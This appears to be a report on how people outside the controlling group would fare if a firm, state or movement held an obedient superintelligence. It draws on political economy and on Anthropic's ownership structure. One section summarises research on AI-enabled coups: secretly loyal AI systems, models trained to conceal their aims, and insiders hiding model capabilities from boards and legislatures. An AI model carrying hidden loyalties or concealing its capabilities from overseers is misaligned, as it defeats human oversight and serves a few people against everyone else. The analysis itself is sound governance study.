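# How outsiders would fare if a firm, a government or an ideological movement controlled superintelligence

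## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human or organisation at nearly all tasks, including those that win economic and military power. Nobody has built it yet. Most writing on its dangers concerns a system that escapes human control and pursues its own aims. A smaller literature considers a system that carries out the wishes of whoever commands it. How outsiders fare would then depend largely on what those in command want from them.

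In this report, the holder is the person or body whose intentions the AI carries out. Much of the literature uses "principal", a term from the economics of delegation. An outsider is anyone with no say over the AI's instructions, whether or not they benefit from it. Outsiders include patients who get cheap medicine from a firm's AI and citizens whose government commands the AI but is not accountable to them.

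### What intent alignment leaves open

Researchers call the work of making AI do what people want "alignment", and they use the word in several senses. Paul Christiano, who developed one of the field's standard training methods, described a narrow one, intent alignment, in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). An AI is aligned in this sense if it "is trying to do what you want it to do".

This definition of alignment concerns motive. An assistant who buys his employer apples because he believes she likes them is aligned with her, even if she would have preferred oranges, because he is trying to do what she wants. Better information would make him more useful but not more aligned. The definition also doesn't require her wishes to be decent, so if she wanted a neighbour ruined, an aligned assistant would try to ruin that neighbour.

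*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls the group whose goals an AI shares its alignment target. The AI works for that group's aims and gives other aims no weight, so alignment itself does not limit how badly those other aims may fare. If the target included every being with a moral claim, there would be no outsiders to wrong. But the concept of alignment does not fix the size of the target. Somebody chooses it, and a developer who has spent a fortune on the system has obvious reasons to choose a small one.

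Outsiders may be protected in a second way, if the members of A give some weight to their interests. The AI itself gives them none, but an obedient AI would act on the weight that A's members give. A small A endangers outsiders only to the extent that its members are indifferent to them, hostile to them, or set on running their lives, so most of the comparison between holders depends on these attitudes.

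*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as a question of governance, asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. It locates misalignment along three interacting axes: objectives, information and principals. An AI that has the right objectives and hides nothing from its holder might do well on the first two and still be misaligned on the third. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) goes further and calls it a fallacy to confuse control over superintelligence with safety from it, arguing that the danger lies in the destructive power such systems confer, whoever wields it.

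### An obedient AI without rivals

Two assumptions hold throughout the comparison. The holder's AI obeys, and nobody outside can overpower the holder.

For this question, the AI's obedience has to last even if its holder's goals change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, where the AI's goals match the holder's present goals, from dynamic alignment, where they continue to match as the holder's goals change. Only a dynamically aligned AI would serve a kind holder who became cruel, or a cruel holder who became kind, as willingly as before.

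If no rival can stop the holder, as assumed here, the holder has what the literature calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on who would govern after such a lead, sketches how one project might gain it. AI that can do AI research helps build better AI, which does the research faster still, so the first project to reach that point pulls away from the others. It might then automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The note calls this speculative and says it depends on how fast and how long AI keeps improving and on how much one project can do without suppliers. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum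 and Dung, 2026), a state with such an advantage could replace the present international anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with a hierarchy.

One party may never gain sole control of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to beat, and others who think espionage would soon erase any lead. Nielsen expects several parties to build superintelligence unless one organisation rises to totalitarian dominance. If there were several holders, outsiders could seek protection from one or play them off against each other. We deliberately assume a single holder, which removes that protection. Only the holder's own wishes would then limit how it used its power over outsiders, so we need to judge those wishes.

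No one controls superintelligence as of December 2026. AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, which Rendall and colleagues regard as arguably an early stage of the self-reinforcing cycle. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AI to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks within a decade, and a few think it already does.

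Private firms control the strongest models. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominated until recently, but that Anthropic's stock market debut has narrowed the contest to Anthropic and Google. OpenAI is still private and is losing far more money. Microsoft and Amazon rely heavily on other companies' models. Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 within a week, partly on news that its models might have broken some quantum-encryption standards.

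### Stewardship, neglect and custody

Outsiders' lives under a holder could take many forms. Three will do for comparing holders.

Under stewardship, the holder looks after outsiders for their own sake, and they keep a real say over their own lives. Under neglect, the holder neither cares for outsiders nor controls them, and they live on whatever it leaves them. Under custody, the holder keeps outsiders alive, perhaps comfortably, but controls them for purposes that are not theirs, and they cannot refuse.

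A holder's announcements would be a poor guide to which of these was in force. An observer could ask four questions instead.

| Question | Stewardship | Neglect | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the holder provide for outsiders? | Yes | No, or only by accident | Usually, at a level that suits the holder |
| Can outsiders refuse? | Yes, and without penalty | There is little to refuse | No |
| Can they leave? | Yes | Yes, if anywhere is left to go | No |
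| Who decides what is good for them? | They do | They do, within their means | The holder |

The fact that the holder provides for people is weak evidence about whether they are in custody, since a well-run prison also feeds its inmates. Their freedom to refuse is better evidence. If a family turns down the holder's housing or medical advice and nothing else happens to them, they are probably not in custody. A holder without rivals could reach people anywhere, so "leaving" has to mean that the holder lets them live outside its arrangements.

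Neglect can do serious harm. Nielsen observes that colonial powers often destroyed or oppressed indigenous peoples out of indifference, because those peoples were in the way. Similarly, a holder of superintelligence who wants a valley for power stations can clear it without any ill will towards the people who live there.

Stewardship raises a problem that political philosophers identified long before AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone, and a colony whose imperial rulers seldom govern it. If freedom is the absence of interference, both groups are fairly free. Philosophical republicans, most prominently Philip Pettit, find that absurd. They define freedom as non-domination, which means not living under anyone's uncontrolled power. The slave is unfree because the master could whip him at any time,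 even if he never does. Joseph Priestley reasoned the same way about the lightly governed American colonies in 1769, arguing that a power that could compel them to pay one penny could compel them to pay their last.

By that standard, every outsider under an unrivalled holder of superintelligence is dominated, even those who are treated well. Critics going back to William Paley in 1785 reply that non-domination is only a more obscure name for security against interference, in which case a reliably kind holder would be good enough. Pettit answers that people can get that security in two ways, by improving the master or by reducing his power over them.

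A holder of superintelligence that gives outsiders the right to refuse might later change its mind and try to take that right away. With no rival able to stop it, the only protection would be a limit that the holder had placed on itself and could not easily lift. Without such a limit, the holder's treatment of outsiders may still be stewardship, but it lasts only as long as the holder's goodwill.

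### Need, concern and demand for conformity

Three things about a holder help predict which outcome it would bring about. Need is what the holder gains from outsiders' work, money, loyalty or peacefulness. Concern is how much it cares about outsiders' welfare apart from any such gain. Demand for conformity is how much it cares how outsiders live or what they believe, regardless of what they want.

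BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises a related distinction drawn by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. Need is personal. Concern and demand for conformity are both external, but concern is mainly about what outsiders get, while demand for conformity is mainly about what they do. Dworkin thought that a society that respects its members equally should disregard external preferences. A holder without rivals would not have to follow this rule, and outsiders should hope it doesn't, because a holder that cared only about what it got for itself would have no reason to help anyone it did not need.

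Concern and demand for conformity are easy to confuse because both can lead to interference "for your own good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* helps by distinguishing weak paternalism, strong paternalism and legal moralism. A weak paternalist overrides people's choice of means when it would defeat their own ends, for instance by making someone who values safety above convenience wear a seatbelt. This still counts as concern. A strong paternalist overrides the ends themselves, for instance by making a motorcyclist wear a helmet when he values the wind in his hair above safety. A legal moralist forbids conduct as wrong even if it harms nobody. Strong paternalism and legal moralism both count here as demand for conformity, because the holder's view of a good life displaces the outsider's, though a strong paternalist may also have plenty of concern.

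A toy calculation makes the combinations visible. Suppose the holder scores each way of treating outsiders as follows:

score = (concern × outsiders' welfare as they judge it) + (demand for conformity × how far they conform) − cost

A need for outsiders would add a term for whatever they supply. That term is set to zero here because the AI is assumed to be able to do their work. The figures in the table are invented.

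| Treatment of outsiders | Welfare | Conformity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide for them and leave them free | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Leave them alone | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Provide for them under control | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Harm them deliberately | −10 | 2 | 2 |

If a holder has a concern of 1 and no demand for conformity, free provision scores 9, while leaving people alone and controlling them each score 3, so the holder chooses stewardship. If both weights are zero, only the costs matter, and the holder chooses neglect because it has the lowest costs. If concern is zero and the demand for conformity is 1, control scores 8 and nothing else scores above 2, so the result is custody. Negative concern means the holder wants outsiders to fare badly. With a concern of −1 and no demand for conformity, deliberate harm scores 8 and every other treatment scores below zero. The result is a fourth outcome, punishment,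 which is worse than the other three.

For a holder with a concern of 1 and a demand for conformity of 1, control scores 13 and free provision 11, so the holder puts outsiders in custody even though it cares about them. With concern held at 1, the holder switches from free provision to custody when the demand for conformity passes 0.75. Cheaper technology can make both free provision and custody more likely. If free provision cost a tenth as much, a tenth of the concern would be enough to move the holder from neglect to free provision. If provision and control both cost nothing, the holder would switch to custody at a lower demand for conformity, 0.625.

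This is a simplification for comparing holders. Real holders would treat some groups of outsiders better than others, and their weights would change over time. Some people expect secure power to make its owners kinder. Custody can also arise from need, since a holder who feared unrest might confine people without caring what they believed.

### Three kinds of holder

A profit-seeking firm exists to earn money for its owners and deals with most other people as customers, workers or suppliers. A national government claims authority over a territory and the people in it, and owes them much more than it owes foreigners. An ideological movement unites people around a belief about how everyone, members or not, ought to live. In each case, the few people who give the orders may have aims that differ from the organisation's supposed purpose.

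"Movement" covers benevolent creeds as well as hateful ones. A movement that despises outsiders has negative concern for them and is plainly dangerous. One that loves them and is determined to save them combines high concern with a high demand for conformity, which resulted in custody above, by 13 to 11.

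## Finding out who gives the orders and who is left outside

"OpenAI", "China" and "the Party" are large groups of people, most of whom would never instruct a superintelligence. To judge how such a group would use one, an observer first has to identify who can change the AI's instructions and who can remove that person. Everyone who has no part in either decision is an outsider, including many employees, shareholders and citizens.

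### Who is who in a firm, a state and a movement

A firm's chief executive runs it day to day. The board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders elect the board. Founders may fill any of these roles, and some hold shares with extra votes.

This chain of command can fail when somebody tests it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which formally controlled the company's technology, used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, which in practice gave them a veto. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

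In a democracy, the executive (a president or prime minister, with the ministries and armed forces) gives the orders. The legislature passes laws and budgets, and the electorate chooses the executive, the legislature or both every few years. Secrecy can exclude the legislature and the electorate. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom (2025) notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death. A superintelligence project with that much secrecy would nominally belong to the American people, but the president and a few officials would control it.

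A movement has a leader, an inner circle that controls appointments, money and doctrine, and ordinary members, who often have no vote. In May 2025, for example, 133 cardinals chose the leader of about 1.4 billion Catholics. Even a seat in the inner circle may offer little protection. Nikita Khrushchev told the Soviet Communist Party in 1956 that Stalin's police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 people elected to its Central Committee in 1934.

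### Whom a privately built AI would obey

Private firms build the strongest models today, so the chain of command inside a firm matters most for now. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar discuss it in the Forethought note on world government. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most kinds of work. They think AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence.

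The argument starts from the written constitution or specification that sets out how an AI should behave. No such document covers every case, and somebody has to be able to amend it. Unless the builders choose otherwise, whoever governs the project will have that final authority. A privately built AGI would therefore answer by default to either the chief executive or the company's governance as a whole.

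If a company's superintelligence answers to the chief executive, and the company's lead is large enough, the likely result is autocracy. MacAskill and Hadshar think company governance would offer only weak protection. A chief executive with such an AI might outwit the board, make a deal with it and the largest shareholders, or ignore them. Even if the rules held, power would rest with the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society. People designed corporate governance to run businesses, and nobody has tested it as a way to control political power. MacAskill and Hadshar say they hold these views weakly.

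They also expect the host government to step in before a company gets that far. A government starts with far more physical force than any company, and it can monitor the company and seize it, or threaten to. The result would be a government project that officials had put together in haste and without other countries.

The US government's present conduct gives this prediction some support. Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026) reports that the government owns stakes in 40 companies and describes these as bids for control, unlike earlier stakes, which were rescues. The public debate over government control now includes AI. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues for taking it away from "oligarchs". Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*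 (R Street Institute, 2026) replies that every major technological revolution produces such calls.

Officials may not need to own a company to direct it. Bostrom lists ways the US government already steers private arms makers. It is their main customer, it decides who gets a security clearance, it places its own staff in their plants, and it can compel them to put its orders first. An AI company under similar pressure could keep its name, shareholders and chief executive while a ministry made the important decisions.

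However, the government is more powerful than the company only until the company's AI overtakes it. To act before then, the government has to know how capable the AI is, and the company's leaders would have reasons not to tell it.

### Anthropic's owners and Anthropic's controllers

An ordinary share carries a claim on profits and a vote, so whoever owns most of a company usually controls it. Anthropic has separated the claim on profits from the vote. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

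| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| F (a single share) | A company of the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
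| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The sale closed on 20 November 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced, so this arrangement is now in force.

Anthropic's seven founders hold a much larger share of the vote than of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. That implies roughly 17 billion shares in total, of which the founders own about a tenth, yet they have 50.1% of the general vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They would then own about 2% of the company and keep the same share of the vote, because the vote belongs to the Class F share.

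*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Together they own 28% of the company but have no general vote. As shareholders they are outsiders, though they stand to become much richer. Public investors have votes, but Anthropic warns in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Lichtenberg notes one exception, which applies when most of the founders cannot agree. Their votes are then split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the public decides.

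As Zinner explains, the general vote, in which the founders hold a majority, fills three of the board's seven seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four. The trust now has four trustees and one vacancy. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The board's independence is open to dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and the trust to take over only once enough of them have left. That handover would begin after the founders' joint company had included fewer than three of them for 90 days.

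On paper, the eleven people who might control Anthropic's AI are its seven founders and four trustees. Two of the founders also manage the company. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Both therefore take part in the vote that is supposed to keep managers in check.

None of these shares gives its holder the right to instruct a model. Shareholders elect directors, who appoint the managers, who decide how engineers train the model and what rules it follows. An observer can use a shareholder register to narrow the search to a few names, but still has to find out which of them can change the model's instructions and whether anyone else has to agree.

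### How control could narrow further

All these arrangements rely on people who can refuse orders. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and their reluctance limits what he can do. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that advanced AI could remove this limit and leave control with a handful of people or just one. They describe three routes to this outcome.

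An AI workforce could become openly loyal to the head of an institution without anyone plotting it. In one scenario, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. In another, the managers of an AI company reject ethical limits on its AI engineers because the limits would slow the work. The AI engineers will then carry out any legal instruction, including one that prepares for a later seizure of power.

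An AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the company or the state while working for someone else. The head of an AI company is best placed to arrange this, since he controls the systems that build the next generation, and each generation could pass the loyalty on. In 2025 researchers could already train models to conceal their aims, but the deception was crude and easy to find, so the danger comes from later systems. Detection methods will improve too, though inspectors may have to work with weaker AI than the company they are inspecting.

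Finally, a few people might have sole access to AI far stronger than anyone else's. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading projects, and a government might merge those that remain. Within each project, security rules could deny most of the staff access to the AI, and AI could replace the researchers who now need access for their work. The people who still had access could use the AI to plan, persuade and develop weapons while everyone else relied on weaker systems.

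Each of these makes the others easier. In one imagined scenario, the US government appoints a Dr Reeves to run a national superintelligence project. He replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him and orders them to make all later systems secretly loyal to him. The armed forces then buy those systems. The project still belongs to the government in name when robots loyal to Reeves surround the White House.

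The authors were writing about AI far more capable than any that existed at the time, and they believe that countermeasures could make the risk very low. But their argument implies that as AI takes over more of an organisation's work, observers should place less trust in its formal checks unless those checks also bind the AI. OpenAI's staff could bring back their chief executive in 2023 because the company was worth little without them, whereas a company whose AI did the research could let its staff go.

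### Counting the people outside

Once we know who controls the superintelligence, we can count who is left outside. Bostrom does this for an American national project, which he compares with a company whose shares people all over the world can buy. If the US government owned the project and every American had an equal say in it, about 95.8% of humanity would be left outside. The excluded countries produce 74% of the world's economic output, or 85% after adjusting for price differences between countries.

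He then compares the two models by their Gini coefficients. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally people share something. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. To calculate it, line people up from those with least to those with most, and plot the share of the total that each successive fraction of the line holds. If B is the area under this curve, the coefficient is

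G = 1 − 2B

For the national project, the curve stays at zero across the first 95.8% of humanity and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle of ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021, so G = 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958, which Bostrom rounds to 0.96. Whenever a fraction p of humanity shares control equally and nobody else has any, G = 1 − p, which is just the fraction of people without control.

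No standard database gives a Gini coefficient for share ownership, so Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92. World wealth has a Gini of about 0.89, and shares are more concentrated than other wealth. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares but only about 35% of all wealth. He concludes that open shareholding would spread money and influence more evenly than a US national project.

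The comparison assumes that votes follow shares, which they do not at Anthropic. Suppose seven founders of a hypothetical company have 50.1% of the votes, and the other 49.9% are spread across the world as unevenly as shares in general, with a Gini of 0.91. The area under the Lorenz curve then falls from 0.045 to about 0.0225, and the Gini rises to about 0.955. That is practically the same as for the national project, and it still understates the founders' control, because 50.1% of the votes wins every general vote.

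Large investment managers concentrate votes too. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 or so largest listed companies. Bostrom answers that voters in a democracy also hand their power to representatives. The parallel is fair up to a point, but citizens elect politicians to govern them, while most savers pick an index fund for its low fees.

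The figure for the national project depends on an equally generous assumption, that all citizens have the same control over their state. The 4.2% includes children and foreign residents, who cannot vote in national elections. Bostrom calls equal influence optimistic and cites the Manhattan Project as a reason to doubt it. If a president ran the project alone, the Gini would be almost exactly 1.

### One ruler, a hundred million or eight billion

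That last result exposes a weakness in the measure. Democracy could collapse into dictatorship, and the Gini coefficient would move by only 0.04.

| Who has an equal say | Share of humanity outside | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | Almost 100% | 1.00 |
| 100 million people | 98.75% | 0.99 |
| The US population, about 336 million | 95.8% | 0.96 |
| All 8 billion people | 0% | 0 |

In the Forethought note, MacAskill and Hadshar count in multiples instead. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number with a say by a hundred million, or eight orders of magnitude. Going from there to eight billion multiplies it by 80, or slightly under two orders of magnitude. They conclude that avoiding autocracy matters much more than extending a democratic coalition to the whole world.

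Which measure is better depends on why it matters that people have a say. If votes mainly protect the voters themselves, the headcount is better, and a foreigner gains nothing when a dictatorship next door becomes a democracy of a hundred million. MacAskill and Hadshar value a large electorate for its moral diversity. Among a hundred million people, some will have thought hard about how to treat others, and the rest will have to compromise with them. A single ruler may not be such a person. Because outsiders have no vote, they depend on what the insiders decide for them, and counting in multiples is the better guide to those decisions.

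The size of an electorate probably overstates how well it protects outsiders. A hundred million citizens of one country don't form their opinions independently, because they share schools, news and an interest in keeping the proceeds at home. They may agree about foreigners even if they disagree about everything else. A smaller electorate drawn from twenty countries could be safer for outsiders.

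The paper gives another reason not to insist on a worldwide vote. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents thought a strongman or the army could govern their country well, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multinational project. A global electorate might therefore be more likely to vote for an autocrat than one drawn from those countries alone. The paper also notes that even a vote of all eight billion people would exclude most of those affected, including future people, animals and any conscious AIs.

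### How an outsider gets in

People can become part-owners of a firm by buying its shares. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, less than a day's pay for many workers in rich countries. People without savings or access to a stockbroker cannot do this, and Bostrom accepts that the populations of poorer countries would have very little influence per person. He replies that they would have even less under a US national project, and that governments, charities and religious bodies could buy shares for them. A US government committee can block foreign investors from taking a controlling stake in a sensitive company, and can limit the votes and information that foreign shareholders receive. A company that has not listed its shares sells only to investors it accepts. Even people who can buy shares may receive part of the profits but no real say in the company, as in Anthropic's case.

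Most people get their citizenship at birth, and almost everyone born elsewhere stays outside. Naturalisation takes years and needs the state's consent. Unlike a share, citizenship costs a native nothing and gives rich and poor the same vote, which makes it the fairest of these routes for those it admits. Superintelligence could give citizens a reason to refuse newcomers. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that a country might increase its population very quickly, with digital citizens or with artificial wombs and robot carers. If an international project gave every person one vote, the fastest-growing member could take it over. The Forethought note therefore proposes fixing each country's voting power in advance. Under that rule, each newcomer would dilute the votes of existing citizens.

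Conversion to an ideological movement looks like the most open way in, since it need not depend on money or birthplace, and a movement that wants to save everyone has good reason to welcome recruits. But converts have to give up their own beliefs, and people who cannot honestly do so must pretend or stay outside. Some movements also define their enemies by ancestry, and people with that ancestry cannot get in by converting. Under the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, Nazi Germany classed people with three or four Jewish grandparents as Jews even if they were practising Christians.

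Buying shares, becoming a citizen or converting brings a person into the organisation, but not into the small group that gives the orders. That person usually still has no say over the AI, though they may be treated better. Which group a person belongs to is still worth recording, because whoever controls the AI may well favour customers over strangers, citizens over foreigners and believers over unbelievers.

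### Signs that someone else is in charge

The last serious disagreement between a leader and the board or parliament above him shows more about who controls the AI than a record of unbroken approval, because the body may have approved his decisions only because it agreed with them. If the leader lost and the AI's instructions changed, that body has real power. But if he got his way by ignoring it, he controls the AI, even if the constitution gives the body authority over him.

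Overseers also need their own sources of information. Davidson and his co-authors warn in the Forethought report on coups that a small group could conceal how capable its models are. A board, trust or legislature that knows only what managers tell it is in the same position as Truman, who was not briefed on the atomic bomb project while he was vice president. It is a better sign if overseers can test the strongest models themselves, using experts who do not depend on the company.

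The same report describes how chief executives might demand unrestricted and unmonitored access to the best models, arguing that this would make them more productive or reduce legal risk. Heads of state could cite national security. Giving one office such an exemption is a warning sign, and so is steadily replacing its human staff with AIs that report to nobody else. A secretly loyal AI is harder to spot. It might do noticeably worse work for everyone except the person it serves, but outsiders will seldom see enough of its work to compare.

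Control may also lie outside the organisation. Anthropic's suppliers have contracts that govern when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that these contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but finds no sign in them that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. A government has stronger means of control. If a company repeatedly gives up profitable business because a ministry asks it to, and lets the ministry decide who may use its best models, the ministry is in control. Foreign customers who thought they were dealing with a business would depend on how that government treats foreigners.

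## Working out what the holder needs from outsiders

A king who drains the marshes that make his subjects ill and an employer who pays for her workers' operations may both be doing it for the money, because healthy people produce more and the king and the employer take a share. Much of what governments and companies do for ordinary people pays for itself in this way. Before treating a holder's good record as evidence that it cares about outsiders, an observer should work out how much of that record came from needing what they produce.

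### Why a bandit settles down

In the 1920s the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people of his territory heavily and kept much of the money. Most of them apparently still preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) explains why. A bandit passing through takes everything, and people who expect to lose everything produce little. If he settles down and keeps other thieves out, he can take a share every year, and he collects more over time by leaving his victims a reason to work. He also gains by stopping others from killing or maiming them, and by paying for anything that raises their income enough for his share of the increase to exceed the cost.

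How much the ruler spends depends on his share of his subjects' income. If he takes a third of any extra income, he keeps spending until the last unit raises their income by exactly three units, which just returns the unit he spent. He won't spend a unit that raises their income by only two, because he would lose a third of a unit, even though the country as a whole would be better off.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, put this reasoning into a model that covers democracies too. Let F be the fraction of the country's market income that the ruling group earns for itself, and t the tax rate. As McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, restates the model, the group's share of total output is

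S = F + (1 − F)t

and the group spends on public goods until the last unit adds 1/S to output. An autocrat earns nothing in the market, so his share is just the tax rate. At 40%, he stops when the last unit adds 2.5. A majority that earned 60% of market income would, at the same tax rate, have a share of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76, and would carry on until the last unit added only about 1.3. It would also choose a lower tax rate than the autocrat, because its own earnings fall when taxes discourage work. A majority that earns a large enough fraction takes nothing from everyone else.

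Outsiders are not part of that majority. McGuire's "colony" is closer to their position. It is a population that pays taxes to a government that serves only the citizens of the home country. Even if the home country is a perfect democracy, it taxes the colony at the rate that brings in the most money, and it invests there only as long as each extra unit of spending brings back at least as much in taxes. A selfish autocrat would treat the colony the same way. The home voters in this model give no weight to the colonists' welfare, so adding more home voters does not help the colonists.

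Olson compares the settled ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The comparison describes custody fairly well, but it assumes that the rancher expects to keep the herd. Olson accepts that a ruler who expects to lose power soon does better by seizing whatever he can.

### Paying the people who can remove the ruler

Rulers need supporters as well as taxpayers. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines two groups. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest number of them whose support will keep the leader in office. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be the party's members and the winning coalition may be a few powerful officials.

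A leader can reward her coalition with private goods, such as contracts and bribes, or with public goods that benefit everyone. Suppose she has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. A coalition of 10 would prefer private payments of $100 each, but a coalition of 100 would get only $10 each and would prefer the public good. At 50 members, the two options are worth the same to each member. In a country of a million people, a leader with ten supporters would still choose the bribes, even though the public good would be worth $20 million in total.

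The members of a small coalition also have good reason to stay loyal. If they help a challenger into power, he may replace them with people he likes better. Their chance of a lasting place with him is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. With ten places and a selectorate of 10,000, that is one in a thousand. Because they fear losing their places, the leader can spend little on satisfying them and keep the rest.

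People outside the coalition benefit from public goods, even though nobody provides those goods for their sake. AI could take this benefit away, because a ruler whose soldiers and officials are AI systems, as in the Forethought report on coups, needs fewer human supporters. A coalition of eleven, the number of founders and trustees who might on paper control Anthropic's AI, is already small enough that private payments are a much better way to keep its support than public goods.

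### Spending one unit to get back 1.2

Suppose a holder spends 1 unit on outsiders' health and schooling, and this raises the value of the outsiders' output by 3 units. The holder captures 40% of the increase through taxes or profits, so it gets back 1.2 units and has a financial reason to spend. Then AI learns to do the same work, and the outsiders' work is worth a twentieth of what it was. The same spending now raises the value of their output by only 0.15 units, and the holder gets back 0.06.

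There are two other reasons to spend. Better-off people may be less likely to rebel, and the holder may feel some concern for them. If we measure all three per unit spent, the holder spends when

captured output + unrest avoided + concern ≥ 1

The figures below are invented, like those in the example.

| Situation | Captured output | Unrest avoided | Concern needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' work is valuable | 1.20 | 0 | None |
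| Their work is worth a twentieth, but they could revolt | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Their work is worth a twentieth, and they cannot revolt | 0.06 | 0 | 0.94 |

In the first situation, the holder would spend even if it mildly disliked outsiders and counted their better health as a loss of up to 0.2. In the last, almost all of its reason to spend would have to come from concern for outsiders. If the spending were worth 2 units to them, the holder would have to give their welfare nearly half the weight of its own. Rich countries probably give foreigners' welfare much less weight than that, since they spend well under 1% of their national income on foreign aid even though a dollar often does far more good abroad. But AI may make medicine and teaching so cheap that a smaller weight would suffice.

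A holder with no concern for outsiders would begin to cut spending on them long before human work became worthless. In this example, the return falls below 1 once the work has lost more than a sixth of its value. The holder would cut the least productive spending first. A first unit spent on vaccines might raise output by 60, and it would still return 1.2 if human work fell to a twentieth of its original value. The holder might therefore keep vaccinating people after closing their universities.

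### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) centre their warning about AI, *The intelligence curse*, on the loss of captured output. They think powerful organisations look after people because people either bring them a return or can affect their hold on power. These reasons are roughly the first two terms of the condition above. Drago and Laine leave out concern because they do not expect powerful organisations to act out of kindness.

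*The Intelligence Curse* argues that once AI does the work, states and companies will stop investing in people and live on the income from AI, much as oil states live on oil. An oil state needs few of its citizens to extract and export its oil, so it gains little from educating the others. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the slow growth and widespread poverty often found in such countries. The paper suggests watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies and the businesses that serve them reached a share like oil's in those two countries, the curse would be taking hold.

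AI could make rulers less dependent on their people than oil has. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its wells. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI could supply the tax revenue, security staff and legal staff that states now get from citizens. Firms might need customers for longer. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models business owners who would support a basic income to keep their customers.

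Part of Drago and Laine's pessimism does not apply to a single holder. They expect several powerful actors, and they argue that a state that taxed its AI companies to support its citizens could fall behind its rivals. A holder without rivals could be generous without that risk. They still regard that situation as extremely dangerous in *The Intelligence Curse*, because no one would have recourse if the holder were corrupt or became so later.

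### What happened in the oil states

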